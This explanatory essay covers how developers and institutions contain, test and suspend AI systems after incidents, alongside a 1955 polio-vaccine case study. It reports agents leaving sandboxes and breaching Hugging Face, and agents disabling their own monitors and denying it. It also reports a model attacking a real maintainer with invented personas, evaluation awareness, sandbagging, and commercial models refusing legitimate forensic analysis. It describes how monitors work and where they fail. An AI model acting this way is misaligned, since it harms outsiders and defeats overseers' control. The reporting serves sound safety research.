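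False alarms add to the burden of containment, and OpenAI tries to filter them out before they reach a person, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Simple detectors first scan a model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious, which produces some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and if they still look suspicious, another AI system investigates the whole sequence of events. The reviewer also checks a random 5% of the activity that the detectors did not flag, in case they missed something. Activity from training runs for the most advanced models goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer can be misled, however, because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe what it is doing, as Fortune points out.

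Still, a rule like this can be worthwhile even if most of the pauses turn out to be unnecessary, just as a small chance that the hospital's system is unsound can justify a day without it. But staff who have sat through dozens of needless pauses may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring on recorded activity from July. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had used the same incident to improve its monitoring techniques.

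On 20 September, an agent in training managed to contact a public chatbot on the internet. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, adds that an automatic stop had failed and engineers had to halt the run by hand. OpenAI then found similar cases whose severity its monitors had underrated. Sometimes an agent's failure to find what it was looking for had been mistaken for evidence that it never got out.

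Detection had improved greatly since the spring, but the ability to stop a model had not kept up. OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces any output, so a model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it is working again. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide, although the monitoring system can now trigger a stop without them.

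### How containment fails

Warnings may never reach anyone who can act on them. Investigators tend to discover this afterwards, when they keep meeting colleagues who already knew about the problem, as OpenAI's investigators did. The failure is harder to notice when the system has interfered with the alarm. On 3 October an OpenAI agent instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for either case. A disabled monitor looks much like one with nothing to report, so staff need to check that every running system is still producing monitoring records, and occasionally send a false alert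 to see whether anyone responds.

A response can also be too slow for the system it is meant to contain, and the sign of this is damage after the alert. On 19 July, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. While they were still working out what the alert meant, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of a machine underneath their test environment, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. With a system that acts this quickly, the responders would have done better to stop it first and investigate afterwards.

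In other cases people know that they should stop a system but cannot manage without it. They grant exceptions until the suspension covers very little, or they hurry the repair. OpenAI had Artifactory running again within hours in early July, but after 20 July it removed the service from that research environment. Perhaps it could have done so the first time, though research would have been slower. A hospital that has let its old ordering system lapse may not have that option. Its managers can find this out in advance by asking each department how it would get through the next day without the AI system.

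### Fallback models

A fallback model is an older or weaker model that takes over essential work when another model is suspended. For example, if a hospital suspends its main model, an older one could draft medicine orders for pharmacists to check, while staff book operating theatres by telephone. The older model will probably make more mistakes, so it needs fewer tasks and closer supervision.

The hospital has to arrange the switch to an older model beforehand. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so somebody must adapt them and test the older model on the hospital's own orders. Managers must also decide how long each service can wait. Medicine orders may need a replacement within minutes, whereas theatre bookings can probably wait a day. There must also be enough computing capacity, because thousands of other customers may switch to the same model on the same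 morning. If the developer plans to retire that model, the hospital needs a contract that keeps it available.

When Hugging Face was attacked, it tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. The company now advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Most hospitals could not improvise as Hugging Face did, because they lack the machines and the expertise.

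A fallback is of little use if it has the same fault as the model it replaces. Models from one developer often share training methods and data, so the previous version may well have the same fault. The research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than customers get, also took part. One of them copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and also stopped the models derived from it. Four days later, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

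An older model may also be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A model from another developer is a better choice but may fail too, because models from different companies also tended to fail together in the tests of paired agents described earlier. Any replacement that is given the suspended model's passwords and network access will have the same opportunities to misuse them.

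If no other model is available, the hospital could run the suspended one under tighter controls. In preliminary experiments on a single test, ExploitGym, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Even at that lower rate, incidents can still occur when tens of thousands of agents are running. Someone would have to put a fallback model in the situation that made the first model misbehave to find out whether it shares the fault, and in the first hours nobody knows exactly what that situation was.

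## Establishing what tests can and cannot show

After restricting its system, the hospital can ask the developer for evidence. The developer will probably first cite the system's clean record. The system ordered medicines for a year without trouble, and it has passed all 3,000 new tests the developer has run since the alarm. Simple arithmetic shows how much evidence this record provides.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

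If a model fails each trial with probability *p*, regardless of earlier results, the probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

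After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers start 10 million sessions a day, a rate that low still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean trials.

Put another way, *n* uses without a failure are still consistent with about three failures in the next *n*. If the hospital's system placed 73,000 orders in its clean year, its record cannot rule out a rate of three bad orders a year. The hospital could accept that rate for orders of gloves, but perhaps not for orders of morphine.

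Even this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the developer ran thirty scenarios a hundred times each, and the model tends to act the same way each time in a given scenario, the 3,000 trials provide little more evidence than thirty would.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the other problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a data-labelling task in a simulated research project. In 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels, which puts the upper bound on the falsification rate at 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without that explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, or about eleven times the bound. The bound was correct, but only for a model that had received the explanation.

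OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work. The monitor raised no flags at the highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same arithmetic, such actions could still occur in as many as one in 18,000 tasks, or about 550 in 10 million. The calculation also assumes that the monitor would detect such a plan. So far, that flag has appeared only in false alarms and artificial test cases.

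### OpenAI's honeypot

Testers can learn more from each trial by recreating the circumstances in which a model is most likely to fail. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a *honeypot*, a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first results.

OpenAI started with the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind that break-in. An agent solves a task by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a target. OpenAI placed a second flag outside the target, in a service in the surrounding test equipment. One such service stored software packages and had a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Getting in took about as much work as an easier ExploitGym task, so an agent was unlikely to do it by accident. OpenAI did not rely on an explicit prohibition, because it expects a well-aligned model to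 know that the test equipment is off limits.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in, tried to get into the honeypot in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately and so often had an incentive to. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI's system card, published two days later, gives 55.4% for Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for a test of the same kind.

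OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate this test, although its training did penalise cheating on other tasks. If so, Astra had learned something that carried over to an unfamiliar situation, which is more encouraging than a good score on a rehearsed test. But the honeypot covered only two services, in unusually hard hacking challenges, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

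The same card includes a much worse result from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. Rewording the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly cut this to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

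Alignment tests are still new. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts them with capability tests, which measure what a model can do. An alignment test has to establish what a model will do when it gets the chance, and that can depend on details the tester thought unimportant.

### Replaying the UK institute's incident

UK AISI had designed that test after an incident of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing seven models on a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI counted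 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so these figures do not measure behaviour in ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But the prompt cannot fully explain the attacks on outsiders, which also occurred in runs where agents had everything they needed.

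During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have been mistaken about what was real, and clearer information might have stopped it. A replay can test this kind of explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode from just before the model submitted its malicious code.

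On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from it. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 steps, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could get hurt. Separately, they asked it directly whether the attack was within the rules and would harm anyone.

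After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The mistaken-belief explanation therefore fails in its simple form. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Some less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability is a poor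 explanation. The evidence about the cause is indirect, because the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who hopes to assess a system by interviewing it, as Chater and Myers suggest. For example, the hospital's system might borrow a password even if it can explain perfectly well why it never should.

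Replays are less useful for estimating how often something will happen. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays began from a chosen point in the original record, after the model had failed at its task by other means. Most runs of the original challenge never reached such a point.

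To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model stopped, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
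| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored perfectly, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not work out how to succeed. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead.

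Astra attacked more often than Sol in the UK test, but in OpenAI's honeypot test Sol attacked in more than half the runs and Astra in none. The models may respond differently to the two kinds of opportunity, since one test offered a shortcut inside the test equipment and the other a route through the internet. Or Astra may have attacked more in the UK test because it had detected that nothing there was real. Either way, a developer could make either model look safer by publishing only one of these tests.

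### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told the researchers so. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

The improvement among the newer Claude models is hard to interpret. In the UK scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

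A model's awareness of being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Astra correctly concluded in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. An attack on a target that the model correctly believes is imaginary is weaker evidence of danger than an attack on a real one. But testers cannot simply discount such attacks, because Mythos 5 had called its targets imaginary when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has mentioned a simulation. That seems right after a serious incident, though it will sometimes overstate the danger a model poses.

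OpenAI's system card reports more awareness of being tested in Astra than in its predecessors. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, the figure for Astra was 41% at one reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and 51% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because Apollo had only three days for its work and Astra showed so much awareness.

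OpenAI tested how much of Astra's better record on the coding tasks was due to awareness of being tested by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is useful evidence that the improvement is real, but the method only excludes tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and models don't necessarily write down everything that affects their behaviour.

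More realistic tests would help. OpenAI built its coding simulation from records of real work, then asked another model to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. That model chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A developer can get closer still to real conditions by monitoring the model in actual use under tight controls, although this is no longer just a test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model only after the model had passed a 24-hour review and gone into monitored internal use.

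### Red-teaming

The tests so far show what a model does when nobody is trying to corrupt it. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately attack the model, for instance with jailbreaks. Even if the hospital trusts its staff, it has reason to care about such attacks, because an outsider could hide an instruction in a supplier's email and the ordering system might follow it.

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tested both models with hidden instructions from a collection of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol.

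An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so the number of attempts matters. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 330 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Testing can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, because other attackers, or the same ones with more time, might find one.

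### Reading what the model writes and what happens inside it

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. The UK researchers learned most of what they know about why Mythos 5 attacked from this text. It often lets an investigator tell a deliberate act from a mistake. If a model does badly on a test, for example, its actions alone may not reveal whether it was *sandbagging* (underperforming on purpose).

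A model's written reasoning can leave out important considerations. In the UK replays, models that attacked mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Flawed reasoning can also mislead a monitor. After a similar incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed it, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate.

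OpenAI expects this kind of evidence to become weaker if current trends continue. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes and less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to underperform without getting caught, it succeeded. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages to itself in innocent-looking text. Most of the worrying results also come from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do this but not that it tends to. An incriminating passage would give the hospital strong evidence of a fault, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the model is sound.

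Investigators can also examine the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer, as the detectors in OpenAI's monitoring system do. OpenAI is studying whether such methods could make up for less informative written reasoning. Detectors learn from examples, so they work best on the kinds of misbehaviour their makers already know about.

Researchers can test these methods by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit quirks of the program that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams, who knew only that something might be wrong, had three days to investigate. Three found the hidden objective through a mix of questioning the model, searching its training data and inspecting its internal activity. The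 fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

The hospital is in the position of the fourth team. Even the developer, which can see everything, should not conclude too much from a search that finds nothing. Suppose the chance of a hidden fault was 10% before the search, and that auditors find three-quarters of such faults and never report one that isn't there. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.9), or about 2.7%. That reduction is worthwhile but not enough for the hospital in the earlier example, which should stop its system whenever the risk is above 1%. The figure of three-quarters also comes from four teams and one planted fault, and a fault that arises by accident could be easier or harder to find.

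### What a safety case adds

These kinds of evidence do not by themselves settle whether to use a system. A safety case tries to settle this with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model secretly working against its developer could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause severe harm in this way.

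Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument as a reviewer would in aviation or nuclear power. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and making its tests public, but they could not find a definition of "severe harm" or a description of what was safe. It was unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and long-term memory. The claim applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The argument also lacked a full analysis of possible hazards and an account of what would make it stop holding, even though it relied on the model lacking certain abilities and Google was working to improve some of them.

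The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing bad code. Both were accidents that required no concealment, though Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case still supports their point. A single change that passes the ordinary checks can do enormous damage, so a hostile model with the right access might need to deceive people only once.

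The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging. They concluded from experience in other industries that behavioural tests of a black box can never be enough on their own when the stakes are high. They would also want evidence about how the developer works, such as how it investigates faults.

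Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to approve the model or had written it as research. If it was research, the gaps matter less. A hospital that receives such a document after an alarm can still ask the reviewers' questions. The first ones, which take minutes, are which system the document covers, used by whom, and for how long.

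### What ordinary software can offer

For some ordinary software, a developer can do better than testing by proving how the program will behave. The stock-control program described earlier orders a hundred boxes when fewer than forty remain. Suppose it waits for each delivery before ordering again and nothing else adds to the stock. Each delivery then adds 100 boxes to at most 39, so stock that starts at or below 139 can never rise above that level. This proof covers every possible sequence of days, including those no tester would think of, and requires no trials.

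The proof requires a readable rule and an exact statement to prove. A frontier model has no readable rule, and "behaves acceptably in a hospital" is not an exact statement. But the hospital can put ordinary software between the model and the pharmacy. A short program that rejects every order above a set dose can be simple enough to prove correct, and if all orders have to pass through it, the limit holds whatever the model does. The model could still order a permitted dose for the wrong patient.

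The table lists claims that the hospital might hear after an alarm, and how far present evidence can support them.

| Claim | Can present evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| The model is capable of attacking outsiders | Yes. One well-documented case is enough. |
| The new model did better than the old one on this test | Yes, but another test may reverse the order. |
| The model fails in no more than 0.1% of sessions like those tested | Yes, with 95% confidence, after 3,000 independent clean trials. |
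| It will fail no more than once a day in 10 million sessions | Not in practice. This would take 30 million clean trials that resemble real use. |
| It misbehaved only because it thought its target was imaginary | A replay can test this. For Mythos 5 the answer was no. |
| It says the action would be wrong, so it will not do it | No. Six of seven models often did what they had called harmful. |
| The new model behaves better and is not just better at spotting tests | Only in part. Testers can exclude suspicions that the model writes down, but not others. |
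| Its written reasoning looks innocent, so it has no dangerous tendencies | No. |
| Auditors searched for a hidden fault and found none, so there is none | No, but a good search makes a fault less likely. |
| No order above the set dose can reach the pharmacy | Yes, by proof, if every order passes through a simple filter. |
| The hospital's system is sound | No. |

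## Choosing between suspending everything and reviewing each system

Thousands of customers besides the hospital may be running the same model. The developer and the authorities must decide how many of those systems to stop.

### How far a suspension can reach

A suspension can cover a single copy of an AI system, a whole industry, or something in between. The right scope depends largely on what people think went wrong.

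| Scope | What stops in the hospital's case | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | The freight company's system | Its own instructions or permissions |
| One model | Every copy, including the hospital's | The model's weights |
| All models built on it | Also the versions that other firms have retrained | A fault those versions inherited |
| One developer | Everything the developer offers | Its training methods or its management |
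| The whole industry | Every frontier model | Data or methods that all developers share |
| One type of use | Every system with access to passwords, whoever made it | A fault that is dangerous only with that access |

A *blanket measure* applies one decision to every system in a class without judging each one. In a *case-by-case review*, officials decide on each system using evidence about that system. Many suspensions combine the two. Aviation authorities grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes but let other Boeings fly, and the US order of June 2026 stopped two of Anthropic's models but none of its competitors'.

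### A simple model of the choice

The rule for stopping the hospital's own system also applies to a class of systems. Let *q* be the probability that a given system is unsound and *B* the daily benefit of each system, while *H* is still the daily harm from an unsound one. Suspending them all is better than running them all when *qH* > *B*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 hospitals use systems from many different developers. Each system brings £50,000 of benefit a day (*B*), an unsound one does £1 million of harm a day (*H*), and *q* is 10%. Then *qH* is £100,000, twice *B*, so stopping everything is better than running everything.

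Reviewers might do better than either. Their false-clear rate, *a*, is the share of unsound systems they clear, and their false-alarm rate, *b*, is the share of sound systems they stop. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, they will on average clear 81 of the 90 sound systems and 2 of the 10 unsound ones.

| Decision | Systems running | Benefit per day | Harm per day | Net per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
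| Run all | 100 | £5 million | £10 million | −£5 million |
| Suspend all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run those the reviewers clear | 83 | £4.15 million | £2 million | +£2.15 million |

In general, review is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*B* − *qa*(*H* − *B*) per system per day, before the cost of the review itself. We subtract *B* from *H* because an unsound system still does some useful work. Here each false clear costs £950,000 a day and each false alarm £50,000, so reviewers should accept up to 19 false alarms to avoid one false clear. If they let through more than about 43% of the unsound systems, suspending everything is again the better choice.

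Suppose that no test can tell the systems apart, and the reviewers clear half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones. The 50 systems left running bring £2.5 million of benefit and do £5 million of harm, a net loss of £2.5 million, which is half the loss from running all 100. Whenever reviewers clear the same fraction *f* of both kinds, the review is no better than choosing at random, and the net benefit per system reviewed is *f*(*B* − *qH*). It is therefore best to suspend every system if *B* − *qH* is negative and to run every system if it is positive.

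This conclusion assumes that the systems differ only in soundness. They also differ in how much harm they could do, which is much easier to find out than whether they are sound. If a system can reach only the theatre schedule and could do at most £100,000 of harm a day, *qH* is £10,000 and it should keep running. Officials can therefore sort systems by access even when they cannot sort them by soundness. They might also accept an expected loss to run a few under close watch and learn from them.

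### Why AI systems tend to fail together

The example assumed that faults in the 100 systems were independent. Suppose instead that all 100 are copies of one model, with a 10% chance of a fault in its weights. The expected number of unsound systems is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 100, whereas with independent faults it would usually lie between 4 and 16. There is a 90% chance that nothing is wrong and a 10% chance that the harm comes to £100 million a day.

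Correlated failure of this kind makes losses harder to bear because they arrive together, though it does not change the comparison of *qH* with *B*, which concerns averages. A hospital in trouble can usually send patients to its neighbours, but not if they all have the same problem. Correlation also weakens case-by-case review. If a test misses a fault in one copy, it will probably miss it in the other 99, so a hundred reviews may provide little more evidence than one.

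The freight company's incident counts against some systems more than others. Suppose *q* was 2% before the incident, below the 5% at which *qH* equals *B*, so everything was running. Investigators then estimate a one-in-three chance that the fault lies in the weights, which raises *q* for every other copy to about 35%. They estimate a 10% chance that the fault came from a training method the developer used on all its models, which raises *q* for those models to about 12%. They also estimate a 3% chance that it came from something a rival developer does too, which raises *q* for the rival's models to 4.9%, just under the threshold. On these invented figures, officials should suspend all of the first developer's models and leave the rival's running.

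Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but we have reason to expect some correlation at each level. Agents on the same model usually failed together in the paired tests described earlier. Different developers also train on much of the same public text and reward their models in similar ways for completing tasks. In the UK institute's simulated scenarios, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders.

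All this favours wider measures, but a wider suspension also costs more. If one developer's models stop, the hospital can switch to another's and may lose only £10,000 a day, but if the whole industry stops, it may have nothing to switch to and lose the full £50,000. An industry-wide suspension therefore needs evidence of a common fault, not just the possibility of one.

### What a suspension can buy

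A suspension can be worthwhile even when *qH* is below *B*, if people use the time to learn something. Suppose *q* is 4% for the 100 systems. Running them all brings £5 million of benefit and £4 million of harm a day, so stopping them for ten days costs a net £10 million. If investigators identify every unsound system in that time, the remaining 96 bring £4.8 million a day, compared with £1 million before, and the suspension pays for itself within three days of reopening. If they learn nothing, the suspension loses £10 million and leaves the decision unchanged.

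The information investigators hope to gain is also a reason to suspend systems only if they couldn't learn as much while the systems kept running, for example from stored logs. Stopping helps when an investigation needs the same engineers and computers as the system, or when it will take weeks and people would be exposed to the fault in the meantime.

When *qH* is above *B*, a suspension needs no such justification, because the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits lost. But the same argument will apply indefinitely unless somebody finds new evidence or reduces the harm the systems can do. Whoever orders a suspension should therefore say at the start what they hope to find out and who will do the work.

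### The Cutter incident

American health officials faced this choice in 1955 with Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which consisted of poliovirus inactivated with formaldehyde. On 12 April the government licensed six companies to make it. Officials released most batches after reading the makers' records. They had finished their own laboratory tests for live virus on only about half, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955).

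By 26 April officials knew of six children who had developed polio after receiving vaccine from one maker, Cutter Laboratories in California. Some lived in places with no other known polio, and the paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. The next day the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. Expert advisers who met on 29 and 30 April agreed that vaccination with the other makers' vaccines should continue, though officials stopped approving new batches.

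A smaller group of advisers met on 5 and 6 May and heard from all six makers about every batch they had made, including those that had failed. Live virus had quite often survived the formaldehyde treatment that should have inactivated it. Officials had not known this because they had asked only for records of the batches that makers wanted to release. The method itself was now suspect, and every maker used it. On 7 May Scheele recommended stopping all polio vaccination until scientists had inspected each plant.

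The scientists visited the makers in the order they had started producing the vaccine. Officials cleared vaccine from Parke Davis on 13 May, from Eli Lilly on 15 May, and from Pitman-Moore and Wyeth on 1 June. They judged batches as well as companies, and ordered one Parke Davis batch off the market. In late May they introduced stricter tests.

In *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1955) linked 204 cases and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine. Only 79 of the patients had received it, while 105 were family members of vaccinated children and 20 were other people in their communities. About three-quarters of the cases were paralytic. A later review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, gives 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

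Polio cases were concentrated among recipients of Cutter's vaccine, which seems to favour case-by-case review, but there was also some basis for suspecting other makers. By late May the Public Health Service had counted 17 cases per 100,000 recipients of Cutter's vaccine and fewer than one per 100,000 for the other four makers whose vaccine was in use. Most of Cutter's batches may also have been harmless. TIME's *Cutter Verdict* reported that the government's investigation found abnormally many cases from only six of Cutter's 17 batches. However, Langmuir and colleagues strongly suspected that one Wyeth batch had also caused polio in Maryland. A review that relied on laboratory tests would have cleared that batch, because extensive testing found no live virus in it.

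The suspension also let inspectors see how each plant worked and led to new tests with larger and more uniform samples. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any batch released under the new standards. But some of the most useful information came from the makers' records of failed batches, which officials obtained before the general suspension and could have requested before licensing anyone. A regulator who sees only the tests an AI model has passed would be missing the same kind of evidence.

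The programme recovered slowly. By the time the government published its findings on Cutter in late August, 6.5 million children had received the vaccine instead of the planned 20 million. The suspension caused only part of the shortfall, as the stricter tests also delayed production.

Those delays mattered because the vaccine worked. In preliminary figures from New York State, the rate of paralytic polio per 100,000 children was 20.9 among the unvaccinated and 4.0 among the vaccinated, so vaccination may have prevented about 17 cases per 100,000. Cutter's vaccine was linked to roughly 37 paralytic cases per 100,000 recipients, including cases among their families and neighbours. If these figures stand for *B* and *H*, refusing a batch for the whole season made sense only if the batch was more than about 45% likely to be as dangerous as Cutter's. The estimate is crude, and nobody could have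 made it in May. But a suspension of a few weeks gives up much less protection than refusing a batch for the season, so it was reasonable at a far lower probability.

A long suspension was harder to defend. Massachusetts kept its ban through its worst polio epidemic, with 3,844 reported cases, according to TIME. In early December 1955 its advisory committee still refused to allow the vaccine because it was not proven safe. Clymer's *State Committee Approves Resumption of Salk Shots* reports that the committee changed its mind the following month. Its members still thought that live virus might cause disease in rare cases, but instead of requiring proof of safety, they compared *qH* with *B* and judged that the expected protection was now greater than the risk. It is unclear how many cases the vaccine would have prevented in the meantime, since it was scarce everywhere that summer.

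Canada's health minister, Paul Martin, kept the country's polio vaccination programme going despite some resistance from the prime minister, according to the University of Toronto's *Polio Research, Conquering the "Crippler"*. The programme used vaccine from only one maker, Connaught Laboratories in Toronto, and nobody had linked that vaccine to a case of polio. About a million Canadian schoolchildren received it in 1955. Officials investigated 58 suspicious cases and found that the vaccine had caused none of them, The Globe and Mail reported in *One Year After Its Introduction Polio Vaccine Undoubted Success* (1956).

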